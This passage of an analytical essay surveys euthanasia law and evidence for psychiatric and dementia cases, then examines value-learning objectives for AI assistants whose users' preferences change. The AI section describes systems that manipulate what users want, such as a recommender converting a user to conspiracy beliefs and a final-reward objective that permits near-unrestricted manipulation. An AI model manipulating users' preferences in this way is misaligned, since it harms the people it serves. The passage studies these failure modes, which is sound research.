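Under a law in force since 2002, a Dutch doctor who ends a patient's life commits no crime if she reports the death and has met six criteria of due care. She must:

1. be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered;
2. be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement;
3. have told the patient about her situation and prospects;
4. have concluded, together with the patient, that there is no reasonable alternative;
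5. have consulted at least one independent doctor, who has seen the patient and given a written opinion;
6. act with due medical care.

Under Dutch law, the patient does not have to be dying, and her suffering does not need a physical cause. The Supreme Court settled the question of physical cause in 1994, in the case of Boudewijn Chabot, a psychiatrist who had helped a 50-year-old woman whose two sons had died to end her life. The court convicted him but imposed no punishment, because no independent doctor had examined her. It also ruled that mental suffering does not, in principle, count as hopeless if the patient has freely refused a realistic treatment.

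Under the second criterion, the patient is the main judge of how bad her suffering is, but the doctor must be able to understand why she finds it unbearable. The doctor judges whether the suffering could improve, because that is a medical question.

When the suffering comes from a psychiatric disorder, the committees expect "great caution". The doctor must also consult an independent psychiatrist about whether the patient can make this decision, whether her suffering is hopeless, and whether any reasonable treatment remains. The committees enforce this only after the patient has died. In one 2025 case that failed the criteria, the doctor had not consulted an independent psychiatrist.

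### The latest figures

The Dutch euthanasia review committees received 10,341 notifications in 2025, 3.8% more than in 2024. These made up 5.97% of all deaths, according to a letter from the health minister to parliament, Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026). Psychiatric cases fell by almost 21%. GeenStijl's *Euthanasie in 25 jaar vervijfvoudigd* (2026), a Dutch blog post that links to the committees' statistics, puts the number of psychiatric cases at 174, or 1.7% of all notifications.

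The committees decline to explain the fall and say it could be chance. They also don't record the requests doctors refuse, which they think may outnumber the ones doctors grant. So the figures can't show whether doctors have become stricter with psychiatric patients or whether fewer such patients asked.

Belgian law, also from 2002, requires constant and unbearable physical or mental suffering that doctors cannot relieve, caused by a serious and incurable condition. If the patient is not expected to die soon, the doctor must consult two colleagues instead of one and wait at least a month after the written request. The Federale Controle- en Evaluatiecommissie Euthanasie, Belgium's review commission, counted 4,486 cases in 2025, including 1,117 in which the patient was not expected to die soon. Psychiatric disorders accounted for 74 cases (1.6% of the total), almost the same share as in the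 Netherlands.

Few cases fall into the psychiatric category, but Belgian doctors reported both physical and mental suffering in 86% of cases, and only physical suffering in 12.1%. In 138 cases, the commission asked doctors to clarify the procedure or the essential conditions, and it approved every one after they explained. This could mean that doctors follow the law closely, or that a commission relying on doctors' own accounts rarely finds a reason to object.

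Reviews after the fact also reveal little about how a request came about. NL Times' *Societal change behind increase in euthanasia; Doctors experience more pressure* (2026) describes research in which three Dutch university hospitals attributed the rise in euthanasia mainly to changes in society and in how people see death, and partly to an ageing population and pressure on the health system. Doctors told the researchers that patients and relatives now press them harder. If poor care leads to some requests, as in Colburn's paradox, assessing the patient's capacity would not reveal it.

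### What happened to psychiatric patients who asked

In the best-known study of the Dutch safeguards, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2016, Scott Kim, Raymond De Vries and John Peteet read 66 case reports of psychiatric patients who had died by euthanasia or assisted suicide between 2011 and 2014. Depression was the main disorder in 36 cases (55%). About half the patients had a personality disorder, and more than half were socially isolated or lonely. Most had been ill for a long time and had tried many treatments.

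Three of their findings bear on how well the criteria worked:

- In 16 cases (24%), the doctors who were consulted disagreed with one another.
- In 37 cases (56%), the patient had refused at least some treatment, most often for lack of motivation.
- In 7 cases (11%), no independent psychiatrist was involved.

The review committees found that only one of the 66 cases had failed the criteria.

Twenty-one of the patients had been refused at some point. Three of them later persuaded the doctor who had refused, and the other 18 died with the help of a doctor who was new to them. If a patient can keep asking until someone agrees, the safeguard is only as strict as the most willing doctor she can find. But disagreement between doctors doesn't prove that any particular decision was wrong, and a second opinion that always agreed would be useless. The first doctors may also have refused because they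 objected to psychiatric euthanasia in general, and the later ones may have judged the case properly.

Under the Chabot ruling, a patient's suffering is not hopeless if she refuses a realistic treatment option, so someone has to decide whether the option was realistic. If depression has removed her motivation to try it, the illness may have produced both the wish to die and the refusal that makes her condition look untreatable. But after twenty years of treatment, a patient may have good reason to be unmotivated, and the phrase "lack of motivation" in a case report doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

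Samuel Doernberg, Peteet and Kim examined how doctors assessed capacity in the same 66 cases. In 36 of them (55%), the report gave only an overall verdict that the patient had capacity. Only five reports mentioned all four of the abilities in Grisso and Appelbaum's model. Doctors disagreed about capacity in eight cases, and the committees generally accepted the view of the doctor who performed the euthanasia. The doctors may have assessed more than they wrote down, but a committee that reads only the verdict can't tell whether a hopeless patient could appreciate that treatment might help her.

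Kim and his colleagues studied only people who had died, so we can't tell from their cases how many others changed their minds. We can learn that from a 2015 Belgian study, in which the psychiatrist Lieve Thienpont and her colleagues described 100 consecutive psychiatric patients who had asked her about euthanasia between 2007 and 2011. Their average age was 47, and 77 were women. Doctors approved 48 of the requests, and 35 of those patients had died by euthanasia by the end of 2012.

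Thirty-eight patients withdrew their requests before a decision was made. Another eight, whose requests had been approved, postponed or cancelled the procedure because knowing they had the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. At the end of the study, 57 patients were alive. Most of them had put their requests on hold and were managing with regular, occasional or no therapy. Six others had died by suicide.

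Opponents of psychiatric euthanasia can point to the patients who withdrew, since each had once wanted to die strongly enough to ask a doctor. Supporters can point to the eight who were calmer once they had approval, and to the suicides. The study can't settle the dispute because it had no comparison group. If nobody had discussed euthanasia with these patients, some might have recovered sooner, or more might have died by suicide. They had also come to a psychiatrist known to be open to such requests, so they may differ from other people with the same disorders. The study does show that a psychiatric patient's first request is a poor guide to their eventual decision, much as a single low reading of a dying patient's will to live is a poor guide to what that patient will want later.

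### Equal suffering and uncertain recovery

Udo Schuklenk and Suzanne van de Vathorst defended assisted dying for psychiatric patients in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2015. They start from the usual case for assisted dying, that a competent person may judge that an incurable condition has made her life no longer worth living. Some people with treatment-resistant depression are competent and make the same judgement. Their suffering can be as bad as that of people with physical illnesses and last much longer. Schuklenk and van de Vathorst conclude that a country discriminates unfairly if it helps one group and excludes the other. They answer the objection that a new treatment may come along by saying that the patient should decide whether the chance is worth waiting for.

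Franklin Miller and Paul Appelbaum argued the opposite in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018. Although Appelbaum helped to create the MacCAT-T, a tool for assessing capacity, he doesn't think capacity is enough for psychiatric patients. Their main reasons are that doctors can't reliably predict which of these patients will recover, and that the wish to die may be a symptom of the disorder the patient wants to escape.

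The evidence on prediction supports them. Marie Nicolini and colleagues reviewed research on treatment-resistant depression in 2022 and concluded that clinicians cannot accurately predict a particular patient's chance of long-term recovery. STAR*D, a large American study published in 2006, offered depressed patients up to four treatments in turn. About 37% of patients went into remission on the first treatment, compared with about 13% of those who reached the fourth. So if three treatments have failed for a hundred people, about thirteen might recover on the next, but nobody can say which ones. Many of those who recover will relapse within a year, but a relapse doesn't prove that they would rather have died.

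Schuklenk and van de Vathorst can accept all of this. People with cancer also decide under uncertainty, and we normally let them refuse a treatment that has a 13% chance of success. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone with advanced cancer who refuses a last treatment will usually die of the cancer, while someone with depression who refuses one could live for decades and may feel very differently for some of that time. The patient with depression also relies on her own estimate of the treatment's chance of success, which severe depression can lower.

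The argument that the wish is a symptom seems less suited to justifying a ban on psychiatric cases. It would apply to only some patients with depression, and it would also apply to dying people who are depressed. In a 2008 study of 58 people in Oregon who had asked about help to die, Ganzini and colleagues found that 15 were depressed. Eighteen of the 58 later qualified under Oregon's law, including three who had met the criteria for depression. All 58 were physically ill, so a ban on purely psychiatric cases would have protected none of them.

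Carefully assessing every patient would address the worry about distorted wishes better than excluding people by diagnosis. Uncertainty about recovery is a better reason to treat psychiatric cases differently, because it is probably greater in most of them than in advanced cancer. But that uncertainty supports stricter evidence requirements and longer waiting periods more clearly than a permanent ban. A patient who has been ill for thirty years, has tried every reasonable treatment and has wanted an assisted death for several years is in a very different position from Mara after four months, even if neither prognosis is certain.

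A defender of the ban can reply that no realistic health service would apply such demanding conditions consistently. In the Dutch case reports from 2011 to 2014, many doctors barely explained why the patient had capacity, which gives this reply some support.

### Canada's repeated delays

Canada legalised medical assistance in dying (MAID) in 2016. The patient must have a "grievous and irremediable" condition, which means in part that she suffers intolerably in a way that cannot be relieved under conditions she considers acceptable. This gives her refusals of treatment more weight than they have in the Netherlands, where doctor and patient must agree that no reasonable alternative is left.

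At first, Canada's law also required that a patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec court struck down that requirement in 2019, and Parliament removed it in 2021 but still excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), this exclusion was due to end in March 2023, but Parliament extended it to March 2024 and then to March 2027.

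In June 2026 a joint committee of MPs and senators recommended keeping the exclusion indefinitely. Senators Moodie, Wallin and Wells objected in their *Dissenting Report* (2026) that more than two-thirds of the 44 witnesses had already publicly opposed the expansion, and that the committee heard little from people who assess MAID requests. They wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Wallin, who has since left the Senate, later called the process "chaotic and exclusionary" (The Canadian Press, *Former senator Pamela Wallin says MAID committee was 'chaotic and exclusionary'*, 2026).

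The senators are probably right that the committee's witnesses were unbalanced. Aiello (2026), in *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*, also reports that most of them opposed expansion. But that doesn't make the witnesses' concerns mistaken, and the senators themselves call the doubts about diagnosis and irremediability legitimate. They criticise the witnesses for relying on opinion and anecdote, but don't offer evidence that doctors can identify the patients who will never recover, which is what supporters of expansion most need.

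The justice minister, Sean Fraser, accepted the committee's advice in October. *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID* (Van Dyk, 2026) reports that his reasons included poor access to mental health care in some communities and disagreement among experts about when a mental illness is irremediable. Neither reason implies that people with mental illness cannot decide for themselves. The first would also apply to someone with chronic pain who lives far from a pain clinic, but she would remain eligible.

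Fraser introduced Bill C-41, the MAID Safeguards Act, on 27 October 2026. It would remove the exclusion's expiry date, so the exclusion would last until Parliament changed it. It would also stop a mental illness from counting towards any part of the definition of a grievous and irremediable condition, even when the person has a physical illness too.

That second change could be hard to apply to someone with both chronic pain and depression. (Mara has both, although she has not asked to die.) Doctors would have to decide whether the person's pain was intolerable without counting what depression added to it. Pain and depression make each other worse, and patients experience them together, so it is unclear whether anyone could separate them. An assessor might end up asking how much the person would suffer if she weren't depressed. That question is about an idealised version of her, and she may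 be no better able to answer it than the assessor is.

The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reported on 19 November that MPs had since voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to the justice committee, with nearly 40 Conservatives in favour. Some Conservative MPs and a Liberal MP who chaired a MAID committee want to split the bill so that Parliament can vote separately on mental illness and on advance requests. The existing exclusion will expire if Parliament does not pass the new one before March 2027.

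### Nearness to death as a substitute in England and Wales

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill did not require applicants to be suffering, so no one would have had to judge how much suffering was enough. Adults in England or Wales could have applied if they had a terminal illness, less than six months to live, capacity and a settled wish to die. Two doctors and an expert panel would have had to approve each application. A mental disorder alone would not have counted as a terminal illness.

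In 2025, MPs passed a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales by 23 votes, but members of the House of Lords debated it until time ran out. On 11 September 2026, MPs rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270, so helping someone to die remains a crime in England and Wales. The Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026) reports that opponents cited the risk of coercion and a lack of safeguards for disabled people. The Royal College of Psychiatrists thought the bill left "too many unanswered questions" about protecting people with mental illness.

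A rule based on life expectancy limits the harm if a patient is wrong to want to die, because she loses months rather than decades. It also means no panel has to judge whether her suffering is bad enough. But it doesn't help anyone tell whether a dying patient's wish comes from depression, and about a fifth of the dying patients in the Winnipeg and Iberian studies lost some of their will to live over a few weeks.

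Limiting assisted dying to people with six months to live also relies on a forecast. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, told the Commons that when he has to say whether someone has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right". This is a problem for anyone who opposes psychiatric eligibility only because doctors can't predict recovery. It is less of a problem for someone who also considers how much life is at stake, since a dying patient who outlives her forecast will usually still die fairly soon.

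### The Dutch dementia case and advance requests

Dementia creates the opposite problem to depression. A person with dementia is usually well enough to decide when she asks for euthanasia, but by the time she would receive it, she may no longer understand what she asked for.

Dutch law allows a doctor to act on a written request from someone who can no longer express their will, as long as the law's other criteria are met as far as possible. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease on the basis of such a request. Her wording left it unclear whether she expected to choose the moment herself. She often told nursing-home staff that she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was too soon. The doctor did not tell her when the euthanasia was about to happen, and she appeared to resist.

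A review committee found that the doctor had not met the criteria, and prosecutors charged her, the first such prosecution under the 2002 law. A court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and set out how doctors should treat such requests:

- The written request must cover the situation in which the person can no longer express her will. Doctors may interpret unclear wording in the light of what else they know about her intentions.
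- She must be suffering unbearably at the time, and dementia itself can be the cause.
- What she says or does may show that the request no longer fits her situation, in which case the doctor must not act on it.
- The doctor does not have to discuss the time and manner of her death with her if she can no longer understand such a conversation.

The ruling gives the earlier self a good deal of authority, though less than Dworkin would. Margo could not have had euthanasia under it, because she was not suffering. Dresser would welcome the requirement that the patient be suffering. She might worry about letting the doctor interpret an ambiguous document together with the patient's present behaviour, since a doctor who has already concluded that the document requests death may take the patient's "too soon" as confusion.

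Belgium is far more restrictive. It accepts an advance request for euthanasia only when the person has become irreversibly unconscious. Six of the 4,486 cases in 2025 relied on such a request. At least 71 of the 77 people with dementia who died by euthanasia that year must therefore have asked while they could still decide. Under this rule, some people may choose to die earlier than they would like because they would lose the option if they waited.

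Bill C-41 would move Canada's law closer to the Dutch position. Quebec legislated for advance requests in 2023, but the federal Criminal Code has no equivalent, according to the preamble to Parliament of Canada's *Loi modifiant le Code criminel (aide médicale à mourir)*. Under C-41, an adult diagnosed with an incurable illness expected to take away her capacity could describe the circumstances in which she would want MAID. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) explains that even if all the conditions in her request had been met, she would still have to be suffering intolerably when she received MAID. Each province and territory would decide whether to allow such requests.

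In *Breaking down Bill C-41*, Paul Magennis and Kim Carlson (2026), who write a newsletter on MAID, compare the bill with Quebec's law and worry that some requests would be forgotten. Quebec lets the person name someone to alert her doctors, and requires health professionals to check a registry once they learn that she has lost capacity. The bill has neither rule. A daughter might have to tell the doctor that the request exists, and could feel that she was setting her mother's death in motion.

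The two halves of the bill are hard to reconcile. A woman with severe depression who can make the decision today, and has wanted to die for years, would be ineligible, but a woman newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's could arrange her death in a condition she has never experienced. The best defence of this difference is that Alzheimer's reliably gets worse and depression often doesn't. But a patient who knows how her disease will progress may still not know how it will feel, and healthy people tend to overestimate how badly they would cope with disability. The requirement of intolerable suffering should catch some of these mistakes, provided that someone can tell whether a patient who can't explain herself is suffering intolerably.

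Quebec's law also covers a patient who seems to object just before an assisted death. Her carers must respect any sign of refusal, but a clinician may first judge whether it is one, since someone with advanced dementia might pull away from any unfamiliar touch. This allowance is sensible, but it leaves someone else to decide whether she has refused. A more cautious rule would treat every apparent refusal as real and postpone the procedure, but this would prolong the suffering of some patients who were only startled.

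## Which preferences does a value-learning system serve when illness changes them?

A carer can observe a person with dementia when judging whether they are refusing, but the designers of an AI assistant have to choose a rule before they know who will use it. That rule has to cover users who fall ill and start wanting different things. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight rules for a system to follow when a person's preferences change, and found problems with all of them. In a small version of Mara's request to cancel everything (C), five of the rules lead her assistant to cancel and one leads it to keep her appointments. The result of another depends on which version of Mara's preferences the designers trust, and the last permits only inaction.

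### How a system learns what someone wants

Value learning usually starts from choices. A common assumption is that people mostly, but not always, pick the option they value more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the standard formula, in which the probability of choosing an option $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

Here $U(c)$ is how much the person expects to value the option, and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks the better one. Suppose Mara, while depressed, cancels nine physiotherapy appointments out of ten. With $\beta = 1$, a system would infer that cancelling is worth about 2.2 points more to her than going, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If she attended nine out of ten six months earlier, the same system would have inferred the opposite then. A system that pooled equal numbers of appointments from the two periods would conclude that she doesn't care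 either way, which was true in neither period.

Chatbot developers often use a related method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Both methods normally produce one reward function and treat it as fixed.

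Carroll and colleagues point out that reward learning picks up moods, bodily urges and false beliefs as well as preferences. A system might infer that people like clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. In the same way, Mara's belief that nothing will help would show up as a dislike of physiotherapy.

### A reward function that can change

Engineers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how each action changes the situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state, written $\theta$, which covers anything in the person that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. What the system does can change $\theta$ as well as the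 situation $s$, according to the probabilities

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

Each reward function can score any action at any time, including when the person is in a different state. The model can therefore represent what Mara, when well, thinks her assistant should do while she is depressed.

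A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If one policy is best according to every $R_\theta$ that the person could come to have, the system can follow it. If there is no such policy, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose scores count.

Mara's request can be simplified enough to check by hand. The simplified version leaves out her resignation, which she can send only once, and treats the rest as a choice her assistant makes each month. The assistant can cancel her physiotherapy and her friends' visits, keep them (by confirming, reminding her and helping her get there), or do nothing. Mara starts in despair ($p$) and can recover ($r$). The scores are made up.

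| Action | Score in despair ($p$) | Score when recovered ($r$) | Effect on Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | +2 | −4 | Leaves her in despair, or returns her to it |
| Keep | −3 | +4 | Leads to recovery, or keeps her recovered |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | None |

In despair, Mara would want the assistant to cancel her appointments every month, even when she was well, but once recovered she would want it to keep them every month, even when she was in despair. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the problem is normatively ambiguous, even if the assistant knows every number in the table for certain.

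### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues express each rule as an objective for the system to maximise. The versions below leave out the situation $s$ and the averaging over chance, because Mara's example needs neither. There are $H$ steps, numbered from 0 to $H-1$.

| Objective | Whose scores count | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as she is at that step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ |
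| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$ |
| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$ |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as she would have been at each step if the system had done nothing | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(a_t)$ |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter the course of $\theta$ | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$, subject to $P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ |
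| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, looking one step ahead | $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ |
| Privileged reward | The person in one state that the designers have chosen, $\theta^*$ | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(a_t)$ |
| ParetoUD | Every state she could be in, each with a veto | $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every $\theta$ |

In the table, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing, and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward $\pi$ is expected to earn according to $R_\theta$. The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguously desirable". If several policies pass its test, the system must choose one of them such that no other passing policy is better for one state without being worse for another.

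Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. A recommender system that learns from clicks over many sessions optimises something close to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Training on human feedback is closer to optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, although it also optimises over only a short horizon. A company that learned a reward function once and then trained a system to maximise it over long interactions would be using something like initial reward.

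### What the assistant would do for Mara

Over three months, the totals are as follows.

| Objective | Always cancel | Always keep | Do nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 6 | 5 | 0 | Cancel |
| Final | 6 | 12 | 0 | Keep |
| Initial | 6 | −9 | 0 | Cancel |
| Natural-shift | 6 | −9 | 0 | Cancel |
| Constrained real-time | 6 | Not allowed | 0 | Cancel |
| Myopic (each month) | 2 | −3 | 0 | Cancel |
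| Privileged, trusting $p$ | 6 | −9 | 0 | Cancel |
| Privileged, trusting $r$ | −12 | 12 | 0 | Keep |
| ParetoUD | Vetoed by $r$ | Vetoed by $p$ | Allowed | Do nothing |

(Mixing the actions never gives a higher total than the best one in each row.)

Under real-time reward, keeping Mara's appointments scores −3 in the first month and 4 in each month after that. Over three months, keeping them totals 5 and cancelling totals 6, so the assistant would cancel. Over four months, the totals are 9 and 8, so it would keep them. Only the planning period has changed, so an engineer who sets it for some technical reason also decides whether Mara continues her physiotherapy.

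The example also assumes that she is certain to recover after one month of appointments, which is far too optimistic. If each month of appointments gave her only an even chance of recovering, the assistant would need to look at least seven months ahead for keeping them to be the better option.

Real-time reward also adds Mara's points from despair to her points from recovery, which assumes that she uses the same scale in both states. If she scored everything twice as strongly in despair (+4 for cancelling and −6 for keeping), cancelling would win by 10 points however far ahead the assistant looked. Pettigrew's weighted sum has the same problem.

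Final reward gives the answer most people would probably want, but for a poor reason. The assistant keeps the appointments because a recovered Mara awards 4 points a month and a despairing one only 2. The sum does not account for the fact that one of them is ill. If a despairing Mara felt enough relief to score cancelling at +5, three months of cancelling would earn 15, and the assistant would cancel. It would do the same if she started out well, because it could push her into despair and then count her relief at being left alone. Carroll and colleagues regard this objective as allowing almost unrestricted manipulation, since it ignores any earlier objection the person had to the change.

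Under initial reward, the assistant goes by Mara's scores at the start, when she was already in despair. Even if she later recovered by chance, it would cancel her appointments and so send her back into despair. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on a user's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would go on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

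The result depends entirely on which day counts as step 0, so choosing that day also settles which of Mara's selves decides. If step 0 were the day she gave her original instruction, before the depression, and her scores then were like those of a recovered Mara, initial reward would favour keeping the appointments by 12 to −12.

Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed without the system. In the example, Mara would have stayed in despair, so the assistant still cancels her appointments. Suppose instead that she had a probability $q$ of recovering unaided by a given month. In that month, cancelling is worth $2 - 6q$ and keeping is worth $7q - 3$. The assistant should cancel if $q$ is below 1/3, keep if it is above 3/7, and do nothing in between. It would therefore help patients with their appointments when their depression was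 likely to lift anyway, and cancel the appointments of patients who needed the help more.

Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids the assistant to change the course of Mara's preferences at all. Keeping the appointments would lead to recovery, so it counts as influence and is off the table. Cancelling leaves her in despair, where she would have been anyway, so it counts as no influence and earns 6. (If she had been about to recover unaided, cancelling would hold her back, and the rule would forbid that too.)

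An assistant with a myopic objective considers only today's values, which are 2 for cancelling and −3 for keeping. This objective is appealing because it gives the system no incentive to manipulate anyone for later gain, but it also gives the system no incentive to help anyone recover.

The initial, natural-shift, constrained and myopic objectives all appeal to people who worry about AI systems changing what users want, and in this example all four lead the assistant to cancel. If someone is already ill when they start using the system, protecting their preferences from its influence also preserves the effects of the illness on those preferences.

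Privileged reward lets the designers decide which version of Mara to trust. This gives a sensible result if they choose well, and it is the natural way to represent idealised preferences. But the model doesn't specify how to choose, and even an ideal target can lead to odd results. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a would-be poet so that he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his ambition would push him to become a poet, and he would then wish it hadn't.

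ParetoUD allows only inaction, even if the assistant can mix actions. Suppose it cancels the appointments $c$ times and keeps them $k$ times. The despairing Mara accepts this only if $2c \ge 3k$, and the recovered Mara only if $4k \ge 4c$. Both conditions hold only if $c$ and $k$ are zero.

Carroll and colleagues admit that ParetoUD is often too cautious. Another problem in Mara's case is that, with these scores, ParetoUD endorses whichever option is treated as inaction. Because she has a standing instruction, "doing nothing" might mean that the assistant keeps sending reminders. If keeping the appointments is the baseline, the recovered Mara will veto any change, so ParetoUD allows only keeping them. If cancelling is the baseline, the despairing Mara will veto any change, so it allows only cancelling.

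### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues use two examples to argue that no rule based on the scores alone could be right in every case. In one, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a believer and want more. He now scores the content at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a believer, he would score them at +100 and −100. Over three steps, real-time reward totals 100 if the system converts him and 30 if it leaves him alone, so a system maximising it would convert him.

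Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it did, she would feel energetic and want it to keep nudging her. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike. But most people would object to what the system does to Bob, while many would be glad that the trainer had got Diana to exercise.

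Mara's table could also describe people in very different situations. In the original story, illness has distorted the scores in column $p$. But suppose that physiotherapy stopped helping a year ago and she has finally realized it. Each session revives her hopes for a few weeks, during which she scores the sessions at +4 and can't bear to give them up. In this case, $p$ is the state in which she sees clearly. Or suppose the appointments are with a group that sells a worthless cure. She believes in its leader again whenever she goes, but comes to her senses and wants to leave whenever she stays away. An assistant that maximizes final reward would drive her to the meetings.

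One objection is that the model leaves out too much, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on these omissions. A fuller model could record how each change in preferences came about, but someone would still have to decide which causes of change are legitimate and build that judgement into the model.

Another reply is that Mara's mood is one more fact about her situation, so a single reward function could take it into account. On the simplest reading, this means scoring each action by her mood at the time, which is the same as real-time reward. On any other reading, the reply leaves open which mood's scores to use, which was the original question. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once designers have chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single reward function. But the rewriting can't help them choose the objective,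 because it comes after that choice.

Records of what people choose have a similar gap. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 decisions in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the cases came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated cases about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often in hard cases.

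Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. A system should probably prefer their earlier answers if they were getting tired, and their later ones if they were working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which was happening from the choices alone. The participants were healthy people making hypothetical decisions about strangers, so the percentages are weak evidence about depressed patients. It would be at least as hard for Mara's assistant to explain a change from choices alone, since it would have only one person's calendar to go on.

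### An assistant with an out-of-date picture

Carroll and colleagues treat the assistant's choice of actions as the problem. More recent work looks at what happens to a person who lives with an assistant that has learned who she used to be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values as a point $V$ and the assistant's picture of them as another point $M$. At each step the assistant updates its picture by

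$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

where $\lambda$ is how fast it learns. Meanwhile the assistant pulls the user's values towards $M$ with strength $\alpha$, and her experience of the world pulls them towards whatever values suit her current circumstances, at a rate $w$.

If circumstances change steadily, the user's values lag behind by $(\alpha + \lambda)/(\lambda w)$ steps. With the paper's default settings ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$), that is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. After a sudden shock, people with a strongly influential assistant take much longer to recover, especially if the assistant learns slowly. They may keep using it throughout, because they judge it by how well it agrees with them, and their values and the assistant are out of date together.

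Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt to people as they change. This doesn't transfer easily to illness, because the shocks in their simulations change the world and leave the user's values out of date, whereas depression changes the values themselves. An assistant that remembered what Mara cared about before her depression would at first steer her back towards it, which might be just what she needs.

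A quick learner has the opposite fault. If one step is a week and $\lambda$ is 0.1, then after 17 weeks of depression only about 17% of the assistant's picture of Mara would come from before it began. When she started to recover, the assistant would pull her back towards despair. The model simulates how social norms spread and uses no data from real users, so these numbers can't be used to predict what would happen to a patient. But the simulation does show that neither a long memory nor a short one is safe in general.

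### Serving a role instead of a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for aligning an AI system with the standards that suit its role instead of looking for the right preference to serve. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job. For a general-purpose assistant, the standards would come from an ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out collectively.

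The paper claims that current training already does something like this, because raters who judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless are mostly applying a standard rather than expressing their own wishes as users. The paper also objects to treating a person as a series of selves whose preferences need adding up, which it says ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

According to the paper, a good assistant doesn't assume that what someone wanted in one context carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It may put her values ahead of her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people's interests.

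This approach handles the three versions of Mara's table better than any of the eight objectives. A good assistant would consider facts the scores leave out, such as whether the appointments were with a physiotherapist or a fraud, and whether Mara's view of them came from a year of careful observation or four months of depression. It could also take into account what she said when she was well, which the scores leave out too.

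The ideal is less helpful for deciding what to do next. If friendship is among Mara's values, it may take priority over her request to cancel the visits. If dropping physiotherapy is a hard choice between reasonable options, the assistant should help her think about it and then let her decide. But the dispute is over whether it is such a choice or a product of hopelessness.

Her assistant's role is also unclear. A secretary whose employer says "cancel Thursday's physio" will normally cancel it, perhaps after asking if everything is all right. A nurse who hears the same thing has a duty to find out more. An AI assistant that runs Mara's calendar, reads her email and talks to her at three in the morning does parts of both jobs, and no long-standing custom establishes which standards apply. Customs can also be wrong. Groll met some clinicians who disregarded incompetent patients' wishes, and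 an AI system trained on their standards would have learned to do the same.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran use the same mathematics for a different purpose. In their approach, Constructive Alignment, an assistant tries to improve a person's well-being over time, while treating its understanding of that well-being as an estimate. Because the assistant will inevitably affect what she wants, it must also respect limits on how it does so.

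Their model differs usefully from that of Carroll and colleagues by separating the person's beliefs, $b$, from her preferences, $\theta$, and what the assistant does from how it presents things. For example, the assistant might ask Mara "Shall I cancel everything?" or "Which of these would you like to keep?"

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits, and give formulas for the first four:

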